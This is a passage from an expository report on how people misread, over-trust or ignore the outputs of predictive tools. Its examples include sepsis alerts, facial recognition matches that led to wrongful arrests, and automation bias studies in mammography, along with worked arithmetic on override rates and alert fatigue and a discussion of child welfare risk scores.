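Staff can also misread a score by overlooking the period its PPV covers. The PPVs in the table count each patient once and cover the whole hospital stay. But the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, and a nurse who receives an alert wants to know whether to act now. When Wong and colleagues checked whether sepsis followed each score above the cut-off within 12 hours, the PPV fell to between 3 and 5 percent. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found a similar drop at a cut-off of 25, from a PPV of 14.5 percent per patient to about 4 percent per prediction. Both figures are correct, but a nurse who knows only the per-patient figure will find her alerts wrong far more often than she expects.

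### A likeness taken for an identification

Police face a related problem when they use facial recognition to search for a suspect. The software compares a photograph with a database and returns the faces that resemble it most. If the suspect isn't in the database, the closest face belongs to somebody else, but it may still look very like the suspect because a large database is likely to contain strangers who resemble each other. Clearview AI, a company that serves police forces, has billions of photos in its database. An officer who sees that the two faces are alike has learned little, since the software chose that face for its likeness. The officer needs other evidence, such as a bank record that places the person near the crime.

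In April and May 2025 someone defrauded several banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran a photo from a fake identity card through Clearview, a facial recognition system, which returned Angela Lipps as a match. Lipps lived more than 1,000 miles away in Tennessee and says she had never been to North Dakota. West Fargo police decided they didn't have enough evidence to charge anyone, but shared the result with Fargo detectives. A judge signed a warrant on 1 July, and officers arrested Lipps in Tennessee on 14 July. She was released on 24 December, after her lawyer produced bank records showing she had been in Tennessee at the time of the fraud.

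The match does not explain the whole five months. Prairie Public's *Zibolski* (2026) reports that Fargo police say they didn't know she was in custody until 5 December, but her lawyers point to a July email telling North Dakota officers of the arrest. Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, also maintained that detectives had taken investigative steps that did not rely on AI. Sottile (2026), in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*, found it unclear what other evidence connected her to the crimes.

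Lipps sued in September 2026. She says in her complaint, summarised in Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, that vendors tell customers to corroborate any lead, and that West Fargo and the state of North Dakota both forbid officers to rely on a match alone. The complaint is one side's account, and no court has ruled on it. It's less clear what the Fargo detectives had been told. According to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026), they assumed that West Fargo had sent surveillance photos to the state's own system. Zibolski said senior officers did not know that West Fargo had bought Clearview, and called the case "a big training issue".

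So the detectives were wrong about which tool had produced the match, whatever they believed it proved. West Fargo's officers had the same match but did not pursue it, and their caution was not passed on with the result. Zibolski's new directive requires a commander to approve each search and allows only state or federal bodies to run it. He did not accept that Lipps was certainly innocent, and prosecutors could still refile the charges if they found new evidence.

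The police department in Reno, Nevada, had no policy on facial recognition. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* describes the arrest of Jason Killinger in September 2023. A casino's software had matched him, reportedly "with 100 percent certainty", to a man banned from the premises. Killinger carried several identity documents in his own name. The officer phoned his sergeant, who told him to make the arrest so that fingerprints could establish Killinger's identity. The officer suspected that Killinger had accomplices at the state's motor vehicle department, rather than that the match was mistaken. In January 2026 the officer testified that such an arrest needed corroboration and that he had none.

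A written policy doesn't reliably prevent the mistake either. Police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 for a cheque fraud at a bank he had not been in. According to his lawsuit, the police department in Florence, Kentucky, has a policy of treating face recognition matches only as leads, but the detective relied on a match alone. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge let the case go ahead in November 2026, holding that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

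Robert Dillon's case shows how an officer can have evidence against a match and not use it. A Florida facial recognition system listed Dillon among possible matches for a man who had tried to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach. Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* quotes Dillon's complaint, which alleges that the officer treated this result as a near-certain identification. Witnesses had described the suspect as a regular customer, and Dillon lived more than 300 miles away.

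Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* cites an estimate by Clare Garvie of the Policing Project of at least 16 known wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States. Nobody can calculate an error rate from this count because police don't publish how many searches led to arrests, and a wrongful arrest enters the count only if someone discovers that facial recognition was involved. The cases do show that officers can treat a resemblance as an identification, with or without a policy forbidding it.

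### Silence taken for safety

In the worked example the tool misses 40 people. At a base rate of 2 percent, only about 1 in 220 unflagged people has the condition, so an operator who assumes that an unflagged person doesn't have it will usually be right. But the risk is that low mostly because the condition is rare. At a base rate of 20 percent, about 1 in 19 unflagged people has it, and a doctor who sends every unflagged person home will miss 400 cases.

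Developers often report the negative predictive value, which is the share of unflagged cases that are truly free of the condition. For the second Epic model it was between 97 and 99 percent. But roughly 94 to 98 percent of the patients in the analysis never developed sepsis, so a doctor who ignored the software and declared everyone free of it would have scored nearly as well. The high value is therefore not proof that patients are safe when the software raises no alert.

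The absence of an alert sometimes tells staff nothing about a patient's risk, because the model has no usable score for that patient. The researchers followed Epic's advice and discarded scores from a patient's first hour in hospital if no blood count was available, because such scores are unreliable. At Michigan, 30 percent of sepsis patients met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and before a blood count, so they never had a usable score. The reported sensitivity of 60 percent excludes these patients. If we count them as missed, the model caught about 42 percent of all sepsis cases there. Doctors may well have recognised sepsis in many of these patients without the model, since the patients were already very ill.

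### Sepsis alerts and the people who answer them

Hospitals have given sepsis alerts to very different teams, so these alerts are the closest available thing to a natural experiment on whether staff can compensate for a weak tool or fail to benefit from a good one.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) examined the first Epic model at the University of Michigan's hospital, using the records of 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays, 7 percent of which involved sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an area under the curve of 0.63, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than one who didn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that, at the usual alert threshold, the model had a sensitivity of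 33 percent and a positive predictive value of 12 percent among admitted patients.

Epic disputed what the result meant. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes Epic's reply that a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms, would suit attending physicians and nurses. That is a reasonable point about matching a threshold to its operators, but the model was already missing two-thirds of cases, and a higher threshold would have missed more. The two sides also defined sepsis differently. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to show when sepsis began.

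Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, recounts later research in which the model's reported success rate fell from 87 percent to 53 percent when researchers counted only the scores from before doctors ordered a blood culture. Much of its apparent ability to predict sepsis therefore came from data that doctors generated because they already suspected it. Better-trained operators might have recognised that an alert added nothing to what they already knew, but they could not have obtained the early warnings that the model failed to give.

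The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, or TREWS, performed better, and clinicians paid more attention to it. Researchers followed it for two years in five American hospitals, three community and two academic. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS screened 469,419 encounters and raised 31,591 alerts. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89 percent of these, 53 percent of them within an hour and 73 percent within three hours. The system's sensitivity was 82 percent, and 38 percent of the evaluated alerts were for patients who had sepsis.

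A companion study in 2022 examined outcomes when clinicians responded promptly to an alert. Of the 590,736 patients TREWS monitored, the study focused on 6,877 who had sepsis and whose alert came before any antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, in-hospital mortality was lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. This is the most direct evidence that the operator's response matters, but the study did not randomly assign patients to a fast or slow response. Clinicians may have confirmed alerts sooner when the signs were clear, or when the ward was quiet and other care was faster too. Adjustment can remove such differences only if they are in the records.

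Duke University Hospital in North Carolina built its staffing around the alert in its Sepsis Watch program, which serves an emergency department with about 80,000 visits a year. Every hour, the program's model predicts whether a patient will develop sepsis within the next four hours. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* explains that clinicians, administrators and data scientists designed the workflow while others were still developing the model. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, describe how nurses from the rapid response team review the output and alert the treating doctors, so that busy doctors don't receive automatic alerts they may ignore.

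According to Nguyen and colleagues, patients received antibiotics sooner under this arrangement. The figures behind such claims need careful reading. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* credits a six-month pilot with improving treatment, but its percentages describe care before the program began, such as the 62 percent of patients who received antibiotics within three hours, so they can't show how much changed. The workload is easier to judge. On an average day, 14 patients met the criteria for sepsis and 7 were at high risk, few enough for a nurse to consider each one.

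Comparing these three systems doesn't show that attentive staff explain the better results, because the models and patients also differed. Mirugwe thinks involving clinicians in the design of TREWS was a major factor, but concedes that its contrast with Epic has no single cause. TREWS also had a better model, which learned to recognise other illnesses that mimic sepsis and alerted only after a sign of organ dysfunction. Requiring that sign makes an alert more likely to be right but may make it later. At Duke, over 20 percent of adults admitted through the emergency department develop sepsis by the hospital's own definition, compared with 7 percent of stays in the Michigan study. As the worked example showed, that difference alone could make the same flags far more reliable. Clinicians respond more readily to alerts that are usually right, so the quick responses to TREWS may partly result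 from its accuracy.

The 2026 study of Epic's second model comes close to separating the effect of the model from the effect of the workflow. The four health systems replaced the old model with the new one and changed nothing else about how staff received or handled alerts. At the cut-off that caught 60 percent of cases, the share of flags that were right (the PPV) was between 7 and 14 percent with the old model and between 13 and 26 percent with the new one, so it roughly doubled. But the study measured how accurate the predictions were, not whether patients survived, so it doesn't show whether staff made use of the improvement.

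Other recent studies offer more evidence on alerts than on who should answer them. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only 3 of 11 studies measured what happened to patients or their treatment. One of the three was a randomised trial in Thailand, in which 68 percent of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, against about 60 percent under standard care. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19 percent lower with an alert system (plausible range 9 to 29 percent). That average combines results from different models, thresholds and teams.

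One program, Telesepsis, added dedicated staff in five emergency departments, combining automatic monitoring with nurse navigators and remote consultations. Nguyen and colleagues report that compliance with a national standard for sepsis care rose from 68.4 to 78.3 percent. Because the nurses were introduced together with the monitoring and consultations, the study can't show how much of the rise they caused. The standard is also hard to apply consistently. Its treatment deadlines run from the moment sepsis begins, and in research at three hospitals, reviewers agreed on that moment in only 36 percent of cases.

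None of these studies isolated the effect of staffing. To do that, a hospital would have to run one model at one threshold and randomly assign wards either to have a dedicated nurse review the alerts or to send them straight to the ordinary staff.

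## Accepting outputs that are wrong

An operator can understand exactly what an output means and still accept it when it is wrong. The evidence against the output is often on the same screen.

### How a wrong output becomes a wrong decision

Suppose a radiologist opens a mammogram that the software has already labelled benign. She sees the label before forming her own opinion, and it becomes her starting point. In what psychologists call anchoring, people who see an answer first tend to adjust from it, but usually not far enough. A faint shadow that she would have called suspicious on an unmarked image now has to look suspicious enough to overturn the label.

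She also searches less, because she can stop once she finds nothing that clearly contradicts the label. Without it, she would have had to examine the whole breast before reaching any conclusion.

A clinician's sense of responsibility may change when she uses predictive software. If she agrees with the software and both are wrong, she can put part of the blame on it, but if she overrules it and is wrong, the mistake is hers alone. Agreeing is therefore safer for her, even if she has doubts about the patient.

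Researchers have better evidence for some of these steps than for others. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, contrasts clinicians who form their own hypotheses before consulting the system with clinicians who anchor on its output and defer to it when they disagree. The review offers this contrast as a framework, not as a description of two observed groups. Eye-tracking studies provide some direct evidence of reduced search. The step about responsibility has the least support. In a 2023 press release from the Radiological Society of North America, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, the radiologist Thomas Dratsch suggests that people who feel accountable for their own decisions will show less automation bias, but his experiment did not test this.

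An operator who is less accurate than the software and cannot tell which of its outputs are wrong will make the fewest mistakes by accepting all of them, so deferring to the software isn't always careless. To do better, she needs a way to tell which outputs are wrong.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known recent test of automation bias in medicine. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

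| Radiologists | Number | Average experience with mammography | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7 percent | 19.8 percent |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3 percent | 24.8 percent |
| Very experienced | 5 | 10.8 years | 82.3 percent | 45.5 percent |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups did about equally well, so a hospital that tested its staff only on such cases could not tell a newcomer from someone with a decade of practice. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of these 12 mammograms wrong. They were right on five or six on average, and the inexperienced radiologists on two or three.

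Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which could lead to unnecessary tests for healthy women. They averaged 4.0 on the study's measure of bias for these cases, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced radiologists and 1.2 for very experienced ones. Their low confidence in themselves relative to the AI may help to explain this. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that their median rating was nine out of ten for the AI's accuracy and two out of ten for their own skill. Their rating of the AI was too high, because only 28 of the 40 suggestions in the main set were correct.

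The experiment has three important limits. The AI system was simulated, so the researchers chose its errors rather than taking them from a real product. The radiologists never read the mammograms without suggestions, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have got right unaided. The gap between 80 and 20 percent therefore combines any help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. Finally, 30 percent of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, far more than a hospital should tolerate.

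A smaller experiment with six readers of breast images used the same error rate. Its researchers think such results show the direction of the effect but not how often it occurs in screening, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. The same limit applies to Dratsch's figures. A tool that is wrong in 2 percent of cases gives radiologists far fewer wrong suggestions to accept, but they won't necessarily catch a larger share of them. People who see a wrong suggestion once a month rather than every few minutes have fewer chances to become suspicious and may have stopped looking for errors.

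### A real tool and an unaided comparison

A 2026 study at the University of Nottingham avoided two of these limits by using a commercial product and by testing the same people with and without it. *Automation bias in action*, an earlier summary by the same team (Taib, Partridge and colleagues), says the ten readers worked for the NHS Breast Screening Programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. They first read the mammograms unaided, then read them again six weeks later with software that outlined and scored suspicious areas. Cameras recorded their eye movements in both rounds.

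The final test set had 60 cases, which the researchers had weighted heavily towards the software's mistakes. The software had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked something suspicious in 14 of the 20 normal mammograms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers' median sensitivity on the missed cancers fell from 71 percent unaided to 39 percent with the software, an increase in omission errors.

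False marks had the opposite effect. On normal mammograms that the software had wrongly marked, the readers' median specificity rose from 21 to 39 percent. In one such case, the software had marked three areas, giving two a score of 35 percent and the third a score of 10 percent. Six of the ten readers saw something suspicious when working alone, but only two did with the software. The readers may have taken the low scores as reassurance, in which case they were still deferring to the software.

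Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, takes the result as a sign that radiologists are reasonably well calibrated about false marks. The readers did handle false marks better than the absence of marks, but Hall's conclusion seems generous. A specificity of 39 percent means that a typical reader still judged about six in ten of these healthy women to need further tests.

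Eye tracking showed that readers searched somewhat less with the software. On the cancers it missed, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) a second with it and 0.47 without it. Taib and colleagues conclude that readers searched less because the marks were missing, and so missed cancers. But the fixation rate fell by only about 6 percent, while sensitivity fell by almost half. Some readers may have looked straight at a tumour and dismissed it because the software had not marked it. The average rate doesn't show whether a reader's eyes reached the tumour, so both accounts of automation bias, that people stop looking and that they look but discount what they see, are still possible.

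*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists with AI support spent more time on suspicious areas and detected cancer more accurately, even though they spent less time on the rest of the breast. Concentrating on marked areas saves effort when the software has marked the right place, but it makes a cancer elsewhere easier to miss.

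The Nottingham study tested only one company's product, and its readers had little experience of working with AI. They always read unaided first, so anything else that changed over the six weeks could have affected the comparison.

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, also compared the same people with and without AI help. Forty clinicians looked for tears of the anterior cruciate ligament, which stabilises the knee, on 200 MRI scans. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a paper on liability law, cites their finding that 45.5 percent of the errors clinicians made with AI help were attributable to automation bias. The match with the accuracy of Dratsch's very experienced radiologists is a coincidence.

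That share doesn't show whether the clinicians did better or worse with the AI. Suppose they made 100 errors without it and 60 with it, and 27 of the 60 came from following wrong advice. Automation bias would then account for 45 percent of the remaining errors, even though the AI had prevented many more errors than it caused. The figure also pools all forty clinicians, so it can't show whether experience protected any of them. Wang and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't depend on experience, which is to predict when the AI is more likely to mislead a clinician than to correct one and withhold its diagnosis in those cases.

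A large trial shows that a tool can help even if its users are prone to automation bias. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists, the standard practice. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard practice. If they had been overlooking many cancers because the software had not flagged them, more cancers should have been diagnosed between screening rounds. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The trial did not test how radiologists responded to individual errors, so it is compatible with the Nottingham results. It suggests that the software's benefit in most cases can outweigh the harm in the few it gets wrong.

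### How far expertise protects people

In Dratsch's experiment, ten years of practice helped people correct wrong suggestions, but they still left most of them uncorrected. In other studies, the protection from experience ranged from very little to almost complete.

The most encouraging result comes from Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. They gave 20 radiology residents written reports on 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Half of the estimates the residents saw were wrong by at least 33 percentage points. Residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 77.3 percent of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3 percent when it was wrong. Residents in their fourth and fifth years, who had all completed a rotation in breast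 radiology, did so in 90.7 and 89.3 percent of cases. In cases of cancer, the first group chose correctly 92 percent of the time when the estimate was right and 48 percent when it was too low.

The advanced residents noticed the bad estimates. Their median confidence was 5 out of 5 when an estimate was right and 1 when it was wrong. Early-stage residents' median confidence fell only from 4 to 3.

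Expertise probably helped so much more here than in Dratsch's experiment partly because the reports put the findings into words. A resident who knew which findings suggest cancer could see that a low estimate contradicted the text beside it. A radiologist looking at a mammogram has to decide whether there is a finding at all, and a wrong suggestion can influence that decision. The errors here were also large and very frequent, which made them easier to notice. Expertise may therefore protect people best when the evidence is explicit and the output is badly wrong.

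A preprint on autism diagnosis seems to show an even bigger difference, though one based on very few decisions. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 21 clinicians to review records of real children. In two of each clinician's four cases, software underlined behaviour relevant to autism and suggested a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, clinicians who had finished their medical training were right 66.67 percent of the time, and trainees were never right.

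Judging by the reported percentages, trainees made only four decisions with a wrong suggestion and trained clinicians made only six. All ten decisions concerned two children. The trained clinicians were also less accurate than trainees when the suggestion was right, at 56.25 percent. Expertise would not explain this difference, and it probably reflects chance or the difficulty of particular cases. The study's more useful finding is that clinicians were highly confident whether or not the software was right, so their confidence would not have prompted them to check.

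*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, who each viewed three X-ray examinations of the arm or hand. Before seeing any AI output, they said whether anything was abnormal. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, followed by its diagnosis and stated confidence, and could change their answer after each.

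The AI had done well on its developers' test images but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study. Its feedback improved accuracy overall, but not when it was wrong. Among students, it also did not improve accuracy on examinations that showed an abnormality. Being qualified therefore helped people use correct output on these examinations, but that is a different ability from resisting incorrect output. Participants' trust in the AI fell during the study. That was sensible given how often it was wrong, although three examinations gave them little chance to learn when to trust it.

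### Tutors and lay participants

An experiment outside medicine distinguishes between resisting wrong outputs and resisting outputs in general. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 lay people recruited through the website Prolific. Everyone took a short lesson on effective praise, which credits a student's specific efforts instead of just saying "good job", and then judged whether tutors' comments met this standard, sometimes with a label from an AI model. In each set of 20 comments, 16 labels were right and 4 were wrong, and the first five labels were always right.

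The table shows how often participants were mistaken when they saw no label and when they saw a label without any explanation.

| | Tutors | Lay participants |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on comments the AI got wrong, no label shown | 51.6 percent | 53.6 percent |
| Errors on comments the AI got wrong, label shown | 66.0 percent | 75.5 percent |
| Errors on comments the AI got right, no label shown | 25.1 percent | 22.3 percent |
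| Errors on comments the AI got right, label shown | 20.6 percent | 13.4 percent |
| Overall accuracy, no label shown | 69.6 percent | 71.4 percent |
| Overall accuracy, label shown | 70.3 percent | 74.2 percent |

The first two rows show why a study needs an unaided comparison. Lay participants gave the wrong answer on about three-quarters of the comments that the AI had mislabelled, but they also got more than half of the same kind of comment wrong when they had no label. The AI therefore accounts for only some of these mistakes. Its label added about 22 percentage points to the lay participants' error rate and 14 to the tutors'.

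Tutors rejected more of the wrong labels than lay participants did, but they also rejected more of the right ones. Since most labels were right, this general scepticism made the tutors less accurate than the lay participants, although the difference was not quite statistically significant with the plain label alone. Both groups would have done better by accepting every label, which would have made them 80 percent accurate.

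This may reflect these particular tutors more than expertise in general. Their average age was 22, and without AI they were no better at the task than the lay participants. Being professionals gave them a reason to trust their own judgement, but their performance on this task did not justify it. Dusunceli Atman's advanced residents also trusted their own judgement, but they were more accurate than their juniors.

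By the same figures, whether the AI helps depends on how often it is wrong. Correct labels reduced the lay participants' error rate by 8.9 percentage points, and wrong labels increased it by 21.9, so the two effects would cancel out if about 29 percent of labels were wrong. For tutors, the break-even point is about 24 percent. At 30 percent, the rate in Dratsch's main set, both groups would have been better off without the AI. This assumes that people would treat each label the same way however often the AI was wrong, but in practice they would probably begin to distrust it.

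### What an override rate can show

Organisations that use predictive systems rarely have figures as detailed as these. They usually know only how often their staff reject an output. Officers using VioGén, the Spanish domestic violence tool, override about 5 percent of its recommendations. That rate could reflect rubber-stamping, but officers who judged every case correctly would have the same rate if the tool were right 95 percent of the time.

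Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no answers on 2,000 cases and is wrong on 100 of them. Three reviewers could respond to it like this:

| Reviewer | Right outputs rejected | Wrong outputs rejected | Override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects every wrong output and no others | 0 | 100 | 5 percent | 0 |
| Rejects one output in twenty at random | 95 | 5 | 5 percent | 190 |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0 percent | 100 |

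The first two reviewers override at the same rate, but one eliminates all the errors and the other nearly doubles them. The third looks the least independent but does much better than the second. A manager who told staff to override more often could easily make decisions worse.

The override rate combines three quantities:

Override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the share of outputs that are wrong, d is the share of wrong outputs that operators detect, and f is the share of right outputs that they reject. Many combinations of d and f give the same override rate. For yes-or-no decisions, review reduces total errors only if e × d is greater than (1 − e) × f. When the tool is wrong 5 percent of the time, d has to be more than 19 times f. A reviewer who rejects 3 percent of the right outputs must catch more than 57 percent of the wrong ones to make fewer errors than accepting every output.

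Some errors matter more than others. A police force may reasonably accept several unnecessary protective measures to avoid missing one woman in serious danger. It would then have to weight the two kinds of error instead of just counting them.

Chen's experiment shows that an override rate can be misleading. With the plain label, the tutors disagreed with the AI on about 23 percent of comments and the lay participants on about 16 percent. The ideal was 20 percent, so an auditor might have thought both groups were close to perfect, but the tutors rejected only 34 percent of the wrong labels and the lay participants about 25 percent.

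An organisation needs to know how often the tool is wrong to interpret a low override rate. If VioGén's recommendations were wrong in 20 percent of cases, officers who overrode 5 percent of them could have caught at most a quarter of the errors, even if every override was justified. If the recommendations were wrong in only 5 percent of cases, the same officers could have caught anywhere from none to all of the errors.

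Override rates also depend on what operators are allowed to do. In the Polish employment offices where managers discouraged or forbade changes, a low rate would have been weak evidence of how well advisers judged the job seekers' categories, because lifting the restriction might have raised the rate without any change in the advisers' judgement.

### What to measure instead

To find the error-detection rate, an organisation has to establish the correct answer in a sample of cases. The sample must include outputs that operators accepted, because reviewing only the overrides can show whether operators were right to reject those outputs, but not which errors they missed. The organisation also needs to measure the share of correct outputs that operators rejected, or it will mistake general distrust for vigilance.

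An organisation that tests whether its operators accept wrong outputs should also find out what they would have decided without the system. It can ask them to record a judgement before they see the output, as Rainey and colleagues did, or have them assess the same cases in a separate round, as the Nottingham team did. Otherwise it can't tell whether someone accepted a wrong output out of deference or would have made the same mistake alone.

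The tool's error rate needs regular checks. In an editorial on the Nottingham study, quoted by Hall, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that people who are used to a good system may overlook a change in its performance after an update to the software or the mammography machine. She recommends that each institution regularly test its system on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients.

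These checks are easier in some fields than in others. A biopsy or later scan can often show whether a radiologist was right to accept an output. In domestic violence work, the police response can change the outcome. If officers protect a woman whom the system rates as high risk and nobody attacks her, the rating may have been wrong, or the protection may have worked. A police force could ask experienced assessors to rate a random sample of files without seeing the system's recommendation. This would compare officers with expert opinion, not the truth, but the force would learn which recommendations deserved a second look.

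Organisations can also test operators away from live decisions, using past cases with known answers and some deliberately wrong outputs. The test should include both missed problems and false alarms, and organisations should score the two separately because a single average can hide differences between them. The Nottingham readers, for example, did much worse than usual when the software missed a cancer but better than usual when it raised a false alarm.

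## Ignoring outputs or using them selectively

No predictive system is always right, so operators who accept every output let errors through. Ignoring some outputs is sensible, but operators who ignore all of them lose whatever the system gets right. Selective use becomes harmful when operators can't tell which outputs deserve attention.

### How alerts lose their effect

Suppose a nurse joins a ward where most alerts are false. At first she checks on the patient after every alert, finds nearly all of them well, and loses time she needed for someone else. When she skips a false alert, nothing bad happens and she saves a few minutes, so she begins to skip more. True alerts look the same on her screen, and eventually she skips one. Hospital staff call this alert fatigue. It tends to last, because a nurse who has stopped checking alerts won't notice if a software update makes them more reliable.

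*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites experiments in which people relied less on an algorithm after repeatedly seeing it make the same mistake. In other experiments, giving people some control over the output reduced this aversion.

A more sensitive setting can catch fewer cases because of alert fatigue. Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients have a condition, and a hospital can choose between two alert thresholds. The share of alerts that staff answer is invented for this example.

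| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 60 percent | 90 percent |
| Specificity | 98 percent | 80 percent |
| True alerts | 120 | 180 |
| False alerts | 196 | 1,960 |
| Positive predictive value | 38 percent | 8 percent |
| Alerts that staff answer | 90 percent | 50 percent |
| Cases that staff catch | 108 | 90 |

With the low threshold, staff answer almost four times as many alerts as with the high threshold but catch 18 fewer patients. They would have to answer more than 60 percent of the low-threshold alerts to catch more patients than with the high threshold. Real alerts can be wrong even more often than in this example, as the second Epic sepsis model's alerts were when researchers judged each one separately.

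The example assumes that staff skip alerts at random. A nurse who can tell from patients' charts which alerts are likely to be true could skip half the alerts and still catch most of the cases.

### Child welfare workers and the middle of the scale

In the United States, people report suspected child abuse or neglect to local agencies, whose staff either screen a report in for investigation or screen it out. Staff miss many children who need help. According to *Better Together?* (2025), by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, most children in California with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier report that staff had screened out. Some agencies now give staff a risk score, and in March 2026 the federal Administration for Children and Families published a brief on the opportunities such scores offer. FREOPP, an American think tank, stresses that trained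 professionals still make the final decision, so the benefit depends on how they use the score.

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, covering 207 reports. The county's tool used past records to predict whether a child would be removed from home within two years, and gave a score from 1 to 20. Teams with access to the tool discussed each report and reached a view before looking at the score.

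Every caseworker had three hours of training. It explained that the score used past child welfare and benefits records but not the current report, and that it did not require any particular action. The training did not cover the technical details, and some caseworkers admitted they had not read the materials.

The teams paid attention to very high and very low scores but found those in between frustrating. One caseworker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me," and another called such scores useless. Their complaint was reasonable, because they had to decide whether to investigate. If children with a certain score are removed about as often as reported children in general, a team has no reason to change its mind because of the score.

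A score in the middle of the scale can mean a low risk. One team couldn't decide what to do about a report, looked up the score and took an 8 as a sign that the case was uncertain. In fact, an 8 meant a low risk, because fewer than 5 percent of children with scores below 9 were likely to be removed, compared with 35 percent of those with a score of 20. The screen showed the predicted removal rate for each score, but caseworkers discussed only the score. The low rate would not have settled whether to investigate, but it was more informative than they realised.

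When a score agreed with their decision, the teams moved on, and the researchers never saw anyone question it. When it disagreed, they looked for faults in the tool. They argued that it gave too much weight to a family's history or to particular factors such as alcohol, or that it lacked context. Some of these objections were sound. The score could not reflect that a parent had just injured a child, because the tool did not use the current report. Other objections were based on a mistake about which data the tool used. Caseworkers expected parents' criminal records to affect the score, and one attributed a score to a single drink-driving charge, but the tool did not use criminal records.

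Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that a score had changed. In both, the team had planned to screen out the report but reconsidered after seeing a high score (16 in one case, 20 in the other). Across the reports, the teams' decisions had no significant association with the scores. The study did not follow what happened to the children, so this does not show that the teams were wrong. The tool also predicted removal over two years, whereas the teams had to decide whether the latest report called for an investigation. The recordings come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were watching.

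Paying attention mainly to high scores can work well. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received a score alongside the usual case records. With the score, more of the highest-risk children received services or went into foster care, and little changed for the others. Later reports of maltreatment also fell. The effects aren't always large, though. *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) reports that adopting such tools reduced confirmed maltreatment among investigated children by only about 1 percent across 121 counties.

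### Chicago's list

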